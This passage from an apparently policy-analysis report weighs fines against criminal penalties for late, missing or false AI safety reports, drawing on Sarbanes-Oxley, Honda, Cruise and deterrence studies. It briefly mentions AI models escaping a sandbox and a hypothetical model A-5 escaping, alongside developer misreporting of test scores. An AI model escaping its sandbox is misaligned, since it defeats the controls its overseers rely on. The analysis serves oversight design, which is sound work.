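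California's Penal Code made the problem worse because it treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as a known falsehood. An officer who swore without qualification that no unreasonable risk remained would have depended on a jury accepting that the belief was genuine. The California Senate text protected good-faith errors about exemptions if the developer reported them within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. It had no similar protection for the yearly certificate.

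On 15 August 2024 the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments that replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones. Legislators could have kept the clause but narrowed it, so that an officer swore to the test results but not to the reasonableness of the risk. Wiener said opponents had misrepresented the provision and that a civil penalty would deter lying to the government well enough.

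The final bill still required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September for reasons unrelated to perjury, and SB 53 then dropped the signature requirement too. Wiener's confidence in civil penalties does not easily extend to SB 53, because its maximum penalty of $1 million is far less than A would gain from the false score.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the Scrushy trial

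Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Section 906 requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a statement with every periodic report that contains financial statements. They certify that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances in all material respects.

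An officer who signs while knowing that the report fails these requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the officer does so wilfully, the limits rise to 20 years and $5 million. The statute doesn't define the difference between knowing and wilful violations, but an officer who is only careless commits neither offence.

A companion provision, section 302, makes the same officers certify that they have evaluated the company's internal controls and told its auditors about serious weaknesses. Many companies responded by having divisional managers sign for their own figures before the chief executive signed for the total. At A, the engineer who ran the cyberattack test could sign for the score, a manager could sign for the list of skipped tests, and the chief risk officer could sign the whole summary. If the engineer had signed for a score of seven and the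 summary reported a four, an investigator would know to examine what happened between those two signatures.

Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive charged under section 906. His company, HealthSouth, an Alabama-based operator of rehabilitation hospitals, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, including all five former chief financial officers, who testified that Scrushy had taken part in the fraud.

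Scrushy's lawyers argued that these witnesses had hidden the fraud from him and were now lying to get shorter sentences. On 28 June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. He had vouched for the accounts with his signature, but that did not prove he knew they were false.

Four years later, a judge in a shareholders' lawsuit found Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay $2.88 billion. The shareholders had to meet only the lower civil standard of proof and argued their case to a judge instead of a jury. Weston Smith, one of the former finance chiefs, pleaded guilty to a false certification under Section 906, among other charges, and went to prison.

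For an AI report, prosecutors would want evidence linking the signatory to the true number, such as a message about the seven or a record showing that the signatory had opened the results table. A reporting rule could create that evidence in advance by requiring signatories to confirm that they had personally read the table, which would make Scrushy's defence much harder to repeat.

### The UK's offences for misleading Ofcom

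The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 focuses its criminal offences on how companies answer the regulator. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can formally demand information from social media platforms and other online services. A company commits an offence if it ignores a demand without a reasonable excuse, or if it knowingly or recklessly gives a materially false answer. Destroying or altering documents that Ofcom has asked for is also an offence.

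Ofcom can require the company to name a senior manager who is able to ensure that it complies. Under the Act, this must be someone who plays a significant role in running the relevant activities. If the company then commits an information offence, that manager commits one too unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the manager knew the answer was false, the point on which the Scrushy case failed. But a manager who had set up sensible checks and been deceived would have a good defence.

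By contrast, the Act provides fines for most failures to keep users safe. It makes some of these failures criminal only after the company has failed to comply with a formal decision by Ofcom. The July FRONTIER Act similarly provides fines for ordinary breaches and prison for defying an order, but it has no equivalent of the British information offences.

No senior manager appears to have been prosecuted under these provisions so far. When the American message board 4chan did not answer Ofcom's requests, the regulator fined it £20,000 in October 2025 and added a daily penalty. A prosecution would have been even harder, because it would have required a defendant within reach of a British court. The same limit would apply to any European offence aimed at executives in San Francisco.

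### Why add prison to fines

The threat of prison can deter when a fine is small compared with the gain, or when the company has little to lose. Founders of a start-up with little revenue can treat a turnover-based fine as a minor expense, but they cannot treat two years in prison that way.

The chance of conviction still matters, because a prison sentence deters little if prosecutors never bring charges. If a $2 million bonus leaves A's executive $1.8 million ahead on average after the fine, a 5% chance of a two-year sentence outweighs that gain only for someone who would pay more than $18 million to avoid a year in prison. Many executives would fear conviction more than this calculation suggests, since it would probably also end their careers.

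The threat of prison also gives a named signatory a stronger reason to ask for the logs before signing, and to refuse if the reported numbers don't match them. An engineer who objects to the false score would then have an ally in senior management, whereas today there may be no senior manager who resists the pressure to release A-5 on time.

Criminal charges can also make wrongdoers inform on each other. If the only penalty is a fine on the company, a junior manager who altered a score has little to gain from admitting it. A manager who faces prison may testify against others in exchange for a lighter sentence, as the HealthSouth executives did. Prosecutors may then learn who ordered the change, though the Scrushy trial showed how easily a defence lawyer can attack such witnesses.

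### Slow cases and scapegoats

Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, was convicted in a case that closely resembles a hidden AI incident. In November 2016, hackers told Uber they had taken its data, which turned out to include details of about 57 million users and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach at the company. Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data.

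Uber disclosed the breach a year later, under new management. In October 2022, almost six years after the breach, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a felony. A judge later sentenced him to three years' probation. At that pace, a verdict in a trial over A's June 2027 summary would come in 2033, long after A had retired A-5.

A criminal case can also delay other enforcement. Employees stop talking to the regulator's engineers once they need lawyers, and judges sometimes pause civil suits until the trial is over. A regulator that wants a missing security control installed should therefore get its remedial order first and involve prosecutors later. Waiting weakens the threat of prison but doesn't remove it, because executives can't assume that prosecutors will drop the matter.

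Sullivan's case also shows why compliance staff fear becoming scapegoats. Prosecutors did not charge the person who was Uber's chief executive when the breach occurred, and Uber avoided prosecution by cooperating. A developer could set up a similar scapegoat by having its reports signed by a chief risk officer who has a senior title but cannot stop a release. The SB 1047 draft and the British Act both guard against this by specifying the signatory's seniority or role. A regulator could also require the signatory to have the power to postpone a release.

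### Vague reports and honest errors

A signatory who fears prison will want the report to contain only statements that nobody can disprove. The chief risk officer's lawyer would replace a result such as "4 of 10 tasks" with a statement that the risk "remained acceptable". Adding a criminal penalty to SB 53 as it stands could therefore make the summaries even less useful.

This objection is much weaker if the law lists the facts that a summary must contain. An officer who replaces a score with an adjective would then be filing an incomplete report, which should lead to a fine, while a false score could lead to prosecution. The law therefore needs to include the list before it adds a criminal penalty.

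The risk of punishing honest errors is more serious in AI than in accounting. Auditors can usually agree on how much cash a company holds, but a model's score can vary from one honest test to the next. Capable people might also refuse a job in which a jury could treat their mistaken forecast as a crime.

The best reply is to confine the crime to knowing falsehood and deliberate concealment. An officer who reported four after reading seven in the log would be guilty. One who correctly reported four but wrongly concluded that A-5 was safe would not be, nor would one who relied in good faith on an engineer's mistaken table. A legislature could also protect signatories who correct a report before the regulator asks, for the same reason that a regulator might reduce the fine for a developer that admits a failure.

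This limit excludes careless officers, whom prosecutors could charge under the British and *Park* rules. It will also let some liars escape conviction because prosecutors cannot prove what they knew. Fines on the company can apply in many of these cases, since SB 53's good-faith exemption does not protect careless statements.

Missing reports should be treated separately from false ones, as they are in American tax law. Wilfully failing to file a return is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison, while knowingly filing a false return is a felony punishable by up to three years. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that someone who sincerely misunderstands a tax duty does not act wilfully, even if the misunderstanding is unreasonable.

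An AI regulator could remove that excuse by sending a written demand when a summary doesn't arrive. An officer who still refused to file would know of the duty and could face the lesser charge. A late summary with no sign of intent would lead only to a fine. Written demands can't work for hidden incidents, because the regulator doesn't know to send one. Deliberately concealing an incident should be punished like filing a false report, provided the statute clearly defines which incidents a developer must report.

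### The right against self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people, but not companies, from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate that employee personally. A developer therefore cannot withhold its test logs on this ground.

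A named signatory's own statement is a harder case. Suppose a law made it a crime for the responsible officer to leave weights without the promised two-person control. If A had to report in September that the control was missing, the officer who signed the report would be confessing to that crime. The officer might refuse to sign on self-incrimination grounds, and a court might uphold the refusal. Courts have upheld many reporting duties that serve a regulatory purpose, including a driver's duty to stop and give a name after an accident in *California v. Byers* (1971). They have been much less willing to uphold duties aimed mainly at people the government already suspects of crimes.

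A legislature can avoid most of the conflict between truthful reporting and self-incrimination by making it a crime to lie in a compliance report, but using only fines and remedial orders for a missing security control. An officer can then report the missing control without confessing to a crime. If legislators also want criminal penalties for the most reckless security failures, they could bar prosecutors from using the officer's report as evidence of the failure itself, while still allowing them to use it to prove that the officer lied.

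## Fines and criminal sanctions compared: cases and studies

As far as the public record shows, no frontier developer had paid a penalty for a late, missing, incomplete or false report by early December 2026, so the evidence on which penalties work has to come from other industries. Car makers are a close parallel because they have sent the US government quarterly safety reports since 2003.

### Honda's missing claims

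Congress created the quarterly reports in the TREAD Act of 2000, after failures of Firestone tyres killed more than 200 people. Manufacturers list the death and injury claims they receive and give totals for warranty claims and complaints. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, searches the data for signs of defects.

Honda left 1,729 death and injury claims out of its reports between 2003 and 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2015). It also left out several kinds of warranty claim. In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the settlement Honda signed in December 2014, the company said that staff had not properly entered the dates on which some of the missing death and injury claims arrived, so the system skipped them, and that coding errors removed others. Honda said it had also read the word "notice" too narrowly, which excluded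 some documents from third parties.

Honda omitted claims from more than 40 quarterly reports. It learned of the omissions in 2011 but waited three years to act, Claims Journal (2016) reported. In 2014 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, found evidence that Honda's reports were incomplete. An outside audit then counted the missing claims. Regulators had ordered that audit in September, according to Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Fines Honda $70M for Lapses in Reporting* (2015). NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), the closing record of the case, says the formal inquiry began on 30 October. Honda settled 60 days later.

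Honda paid $35 million for the missing death and injury claims and another $35 million for the warranty data. The $70 million total was 0.06% of its annual worldwide revenue of about $110 billion. At the same rate, Developer A would pay about $13 million for lying about A-5's score, while the lie is worth $150 million to it.

NHTSA could charge up to $7,000 a day for each violation, but Congress had capped the total for a related series of violations at $35 million. Without the cap, if each of the 1,729 missing claims had counted as a separate violation for one year, the fine at the maximum rate would have been $4.4 billion. The Obama administration asked Congress to raise the cap to $300 million. In December 2015 Congress raised it to $105 million, and inflation adjustments had brought it to about $139 million by 2025.

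The TREAD Act also allows up to 15 years in prison for lying to NHTSA or withholding information from it. No prosecution under this criminal provision appears on the public record. The provision applies only if the offender specifically intended to mislead the government about a safety defect that had caused death or serious injury, and it protects some people who correct their reports within a reasonable time. In 2015 prosecutors charged General Motors with hiding a deadly ignition-switch defect from NHTSA, but they used the general false-statement and wire fraud laws instead.

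The settlement left Honda open to criminal charges, but none appear to have followed. A coding error does not show criminal intent. Honda's conduct in the three years after 2011 is harder to excuse, but a prosecutor would still have had to show that someone kept quiet to mislead NHTSA about a particular defect.

The settlement's remedial terms probably did more for road safety than the fine. Honda had 60 days to supply the missing death and injury reports and 180 days for the rest. It had to write new procedures, train its staff every year and pay for two outside audits. It also had to let NHTSA publish the audit reports and waive any right to keep them confidential.

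It is hard to tell whether Honda's fine deterred other car makers. In December 2015 Fiat Chrysler agreed to pay $70 million for the same kind of failure, which also went back to 2003. Its omissions began long before Honda's fine, so they aren't evidence that the fine failed to deter. But in more than a decade, the threat of prison sentences had not made either company check its own databases. Fiat Chrysler found most of the problem after NHTSA pointed out a discrepancy in its data.

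### Cruise and the crash report

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

The next morning, Cruise staff described the crash to NHTSA by video call and did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a recording, but the part with the dragging did not play. Cruise's written report that afternoon also omitted the dragging, as did a second report eight days later. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise dates the first accurate report to 3 November. It also states that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on 3 October, before filing the first report, so the regulator already had evidence of the omission when that report arrived.

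Other regulators were worse informed. A Cruise official did not mention the dragging when phoning an analyst at the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid driverless rides, according to Lincoln Daily News' *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met its regulators.

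| Date | Who acted | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Driverless permits suspended at once, with no end date |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million and two years of extra reporting |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine and three years of conditions |
| December 2024 | GM | End of funding for the robotaxi business |

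Cruise first offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000. The commission asked why the company should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld the full story. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise eventually paid that amount, the most the commission could charge.

The criminal case against Cruise ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it if the company meets certain conditions. Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record, intending to influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors credited Cruise for cooperating and for the departure of the employees responsible. None of those employees appears to have been charged.

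The criminal fine was a third of NHTSA's civil fine. Federal law normally caps a company's fine for a felony at $500,000, unless prosecutors can prove how much the company gained or others lost. The criminal case therefore added little to the financial penalty, but it did add a public admission, annual reports to prosecutors and the threat of a trial.

The three fines totaled $2.1 million. GM had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* reports that GM's chief executive said in 2023 that the business could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. The prospect of $2.1 million in fines would not have led anyone with that forecast in mind to change a report.

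The permit suspension had a much greater effect than the fines. It came 22 days after the crash, while the first fine took eight months, and it ended Cruise's driverless service in California. Two days later, Cruise paused driverless operations across the country, and it never fully recovered. The company also dismissed nine executives, so some individuals lost much more than the company did in fines.

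The suspension was only partly a punishment for bad reporting, however. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists misrepresentation as one ground but also includes a finding that the cars were unsafe. A fully honest report might have led to the same suspension, perhaps sooner. GM's withdrawal is even weaker evidence. For more than a year after the pause, its executives kept saying they were committed to Cruise (Mathews, 2024), and when they gave up they cited cost and competition.

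The most effective step in the Cruise case was stopping the company, which California could do within a day because Cruise needed a permit. Developer A needs no comparable permit under SB 53, so the state could not stop it the same way.

### What a falling count can mean

The Honda and Cruise cases show what happened to those two companies but not how other companies responded. Researchers usually measure that response by counting violations before and after a penalty, but this count can be badly misleading for reporting duties.

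The regulator sees how many incidents developers report, but not how many happen. Suppose developers have 100 incidents in a year and report 60 of them. A legislature then triples the fine for incidents, and the next year developers report 45. The law may have worked, with incidents falling to 75 and developers still reporting 60% of them. Or developers may have had 100 incidents again and reported only 45%. Even 150 incidents with 30% reported would give the same count.

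A penalty aimed at concealment makes incidents appear to increase when it works. If developers still have 100 incidents but now report 90 instead of 60, the law has succeeded, even though the official count has risen by half.

To tell whether a company is behaving better or just hiding more, researchers need a measurement that the company does not control. The repeat readings in the Gujarat audit trial provided one, and China's air monitors provide another. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) studied China's automation of these monitors, which made readings harder for local officials to alter. Reported levels of PM10, a kind of fine dust, immediately rose by 35%, largely because the earlier figures had been too low.

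Karplus, Zhang and Almond found the same problem after China tightened its sulphur dioxide limits for coal power plants. In *Quantifying Coal Power Plant Responses to Tighter SO2 Emissions Standards in China* (2018), they compared readings from monitors in the plants' chimneys with satellite data. The monitors recorded large falls in sulphur dioxide after the new limits took effect. Satellites showed matching changes in regions with the milder limits but not in those with the toughest, which suggests that some plants under the toughest limits reported larger cuts than they made.

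*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California safety inspectors chose at random with 409 similar ones that they could have chosen but did not. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces and the cost of injuries by 26%. The figures came from workers' compensation claims, which injured workers have a financial reason to file, so an employer could not improve the result just by leaving an accident out of its log. The study is good evidence that inspections change conduct, but it cannot show how much of the effect came from the fines that inspectors may impose.

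### Fines and pollution from paper mills

American paper mills measure their own water pollution and report it to the government every month. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) uses these reports from 217 large mills, mostly filed in the 1990s, to examine what happened after a regulator fined one of the mills.

In the year after a mill was fined, the violation rate across the whole state fell by about two-thirds. Mills that had not been fined improved almost as much as the one that had. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to each fine changing what managers believed about the regulator. Warning letters and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

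If the same holds for AI, the first fine for a reporting failure could matter much more than its size suggests, because the other large developers would all hear of it. If a regulator never fined anyone, they would also learn that they are unlikely to be fined.

The mills reported their own violations, though, so the fall could in principle reflect falsified readings. One reason to doubt this is that a manager who knowingly files a false reading under the Clean Water Act can go to prison for up to two years. Inspectors also visit the mills and take samples. The threat of prison may therefore have kept the reports accurate while the fines reduced the pollution. Shimshack and Ward did not set out to test this explanation, but it fits their results better than treating fines and prison as alternatives. For AI, California has adopted only the fines, as SB 53 has no offence for a false summary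 and gives nobody the right to inspect the logs.

*What Works? A Systematic Review of Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Simpson, Rorie and Alper, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies and grouped them by what the government had used: laws, punishment, regulatory policies such as inspections, or a combination of these. Neither laws nor punishment alone had a consistent deterrent effect. Regular inspections with some education for the industry looked more promising, and combinations of measures had the most reliable effect.

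This is consistent with the paper-mill result, because the mills already faced monthly reporting, inspections and criminal liability for lying, so the fine was one part of a combination. But the review averages over very different offences, from pollution to price-fixing, and many of the studies behind it counted only recorded violations. Its results therefore don't show how much of an apparent effect, or of a missing one, came from changes in detection.

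### Certainty against severity

Under the expected-penalty condition, pF > G, doubling the probability of paying a fine has the same effect as doubling the fine. The evidence mostly favours raising the probability. Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of decades of criminology research, concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more convincingly than the length of the sentence. Most of that research concerns street crime, and a company with a legal department may weigh the risks differently.

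A Danish tax experiment comes closer, because the offence was a false report. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner, Pedersen and Saez, 2011) studied more than 40,000 people, some of whom the tax authority audited at random. Evasion was close to zero on income that an employer or bank had also reported, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. The authority then sent some people letters warning of an audit. Those people reported more income even though the penalties had not changed, and the effect was larger when the letter said an audit was certain than when it gave a 50% chance.

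For AI, the closest equivalent to a bank's report is a test result that an outside evaluator sends directly to the regulator. If Developer A knew that the regulator already had the score of seven, it would have little reason to report a four. The Danish experiment studied people rather than companies, but it has an unusual strength in that auditors checked the returns themselves.

In Lana Friesen's laboratory experiment, *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (2012), volunteers played firms deciding whether to obey a rule. By contrast with the evidence above, a larger fine deterred them more than a higher chance of inspection when both raised the expected fine by the same amount. However, the volunteers knew the exact odds of inspection, while A's managers would have to guess theirs. If they have never seen a regulator check a summary, they may guess close to zero, and a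 higher maximum fine would then do little to deter them.

Fines can also make detection more likely if offenders who confess pay less. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has let the first member of a cartel to confess avoid prosecution. Cartels are secret, so a fall in cases could mean either fewer cartels or better hiding. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) therefore looked at the timing. If the policy made cartels easier to catch, cases should rise at first, and if it also deterred new ones, cases should later fall below the old level. Cases followed that pattern, and Miller's model estimated that detection rose by 62% and that companies formed 59% fewer cartels. A regulator that offered AI developers lower fines for correcting their own reports should likewise hope for a jump in corrections in the first year, and not treat it as a sign of failure.

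### When executives are personally liable

No study appears to compare fines directly with criminal sanctions for false reports to a regulator. Sarbanes-Oxley and the UK's Online Safety Act create suitable offences, but prosecutors have rarely used those in Sarbanes-Oxley and have apparently never used those in the Online Safety Act against senior managers. Recent evidence on personal liability comes mainly from workplace safety.

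South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect in January 2022. Under the act, an executive who neglects certain safety duties faces at least a year in prison if a worker then dies. At first it covered workplaces with 50 or more employees and large construction projects. Deaths are much harder for companies to hide than violations, so the official death figures are fairly accurate.

South Korea's law on workplace deaths, which carries prison sentences, shows little sign of deterrence in its early years. In the larger workplaces that the law covered, the labour ministry counted 248 deaths in 2021 and 244 in 2023, a fall of under 2%. In smaller workplaces, which the law did not reach until 2024, deaths fell by 19% over the same period, from 435 to 354. This is not a controlled comparison, and a slump in construction may have reduced deaths on small sites in particular. But a large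 effect from the threat of prison should have been visible. Slow enforcement may explain the result. In 2025 the research service of South Korea's parliament found that most cases were still unresolved and that courts had suspended most of the prison sentences.

Personal penalties can also make reports less accurate. In 2004 China gave each province a ceiling for accidental deaths and made officials' promotions depend on staying under it. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found that provinces reported death totals just below their ceilings suspiciously often and just above them very rarely. Officials could lose promotions over the deaths but not over lying about them. Sending A's chief risk officer to prison because A-5 escaped would create the same temptation to misreport, which a law could avoid by punishing only a false account of the escape.

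Personal liability may also drive good people away. When India increased the personal liability of independent directors, some people became unwilling to serve on boards, particularly at companies with high legal risk, according to *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?* (Naaraayanan and Nielsen, 2021). A frontier developer would also have high legal risk. The study did not measure whether the directors who stayed behaved better.

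Prosecutors often don't charge individuals when they reach an agreement with a company. The law professor Brandon Garrett examined 306 deferred prosecution and similar agreements with companies from 2001 to 2014 in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015). Prosecutors also charged an officer or employee in only about a third of them, so Cruise's outcome was normal. An executive at A who read that record might reasonably consider a personal charge much less likely than a fine on the company, even after the lie came out.

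### AI reporting rules so far

California's SB 53 is the only American frontier AI law that developers could have broken by December 2026, since New York's and Illinois's had not yet taken effect. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaching its own framework, and the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that the alleged breach was especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Ten months after the accusation, Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced no case over it. That does not clear OpenAI, since his office may have found no violation, may still be investigating, or may have decided that a $1 million penalty did not justify a lawsuit.

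The hack of Hugging Face has given Bonta's office much more work, though SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained. The first major incident after the law took effect therefore tested the state's older statutes rather than SB 53.

Some of the allegations in Bonta's lawsuit would nonetheless fit a reporting case. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If a court agrees, the case will show that a subpoena achieves little against a company that answers slowly.

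The California Attorney General's Office said in September that it was monitoring compliance with state law across the AI industry. In an interview Cheng reported in *Rob Bonta* (2026), Attorney General Bonta said the office was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

Other states have also used their general powers. In August, 15 of them demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), and the Alabama Attorney General followed with a subpoena. By October, the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly stepping up an investigation of several developers, as Duball noted in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

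Private groups have accused more companies than any government has. In November the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups prepared a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, so Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on that older statute and asks for court orders instead of fines. Private plaintiffs suing under it must show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for advocacy groups.

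By early December the European Commission had not opened a formal proceeding or fined anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It had held its powers for only four months, so this is weak evidence of how it will use them. Developers filing their December summaries had not yet seen a regulator punish a bad one.

### Matching sanctions to failures

The evidence is strongest on how to detect false reports, with randomised trials supporting audits and independent data. It is weakest on how to punish the people who sign them, because the case for prison rests mostly on theory and on the apparent honesty of paper mills' figures. This is a reason to build the checks first, but there is still a case for making it a crime to knowingly file a false report, because a fine on the company may never reach the executive who chose to lie.

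Late reporting needs the lightest penalty. In 2014 NHTSA fined GM $441,000, or $7,000 a day for 63 days, for not fully answering a formal demand on time. A daily fine is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but GM could afford this one indefinitely, so the amount has to rise if the company still does not answer.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer give some support for escalating penalties in *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020). They modelled how the US Environmental Protection Agency treats industrial plants, which face much higher fines for repeat offences. They estimated that pollution damage would have been 164% higher if the agency had charged the same total in fines but ignored each plant's record. The estimate comes from a model, not an experiment, and the plants were not defying orders. It is still the closest quantitative evidence for punishing a company that ignores an order much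 more harshly than one that has made a first mistake.

| Reporting failure | Sanction the evidence best supports | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Late | An automatic daily fine that rises with time | Weak. Regulators use such fines, but their effect on lateness is largely unmeasured, and the Haifa day-care study warns against tiny ones |
| Missing | A written demand, then daily fines larger than the gain from silence | Moderate. Fines cut violations at paper mills, where regulators could easily see a breach |
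| Incomplete | An order to supply the missing facts and an independent audit, with a fine for carelessness or repetition | Moderate. The Gujarat trial supports independent audits; Honda shows what an order can recover |
| Knowingly false, including a hidden incident | Independent checks and a company fine well above the gain, plus prosecution of individuals who knew | Strong for checks, from Denmark and Gujarat; moderate for fines; weak for prosecution |
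| Defiance of an order | Rapidly rising fines, then suspension of the model, with criminal charges for wilful defiance | Moderate for escalation, from one model of pollution enforcement; weak for suspension, from the single case of Cruise; weak for criminal charges |
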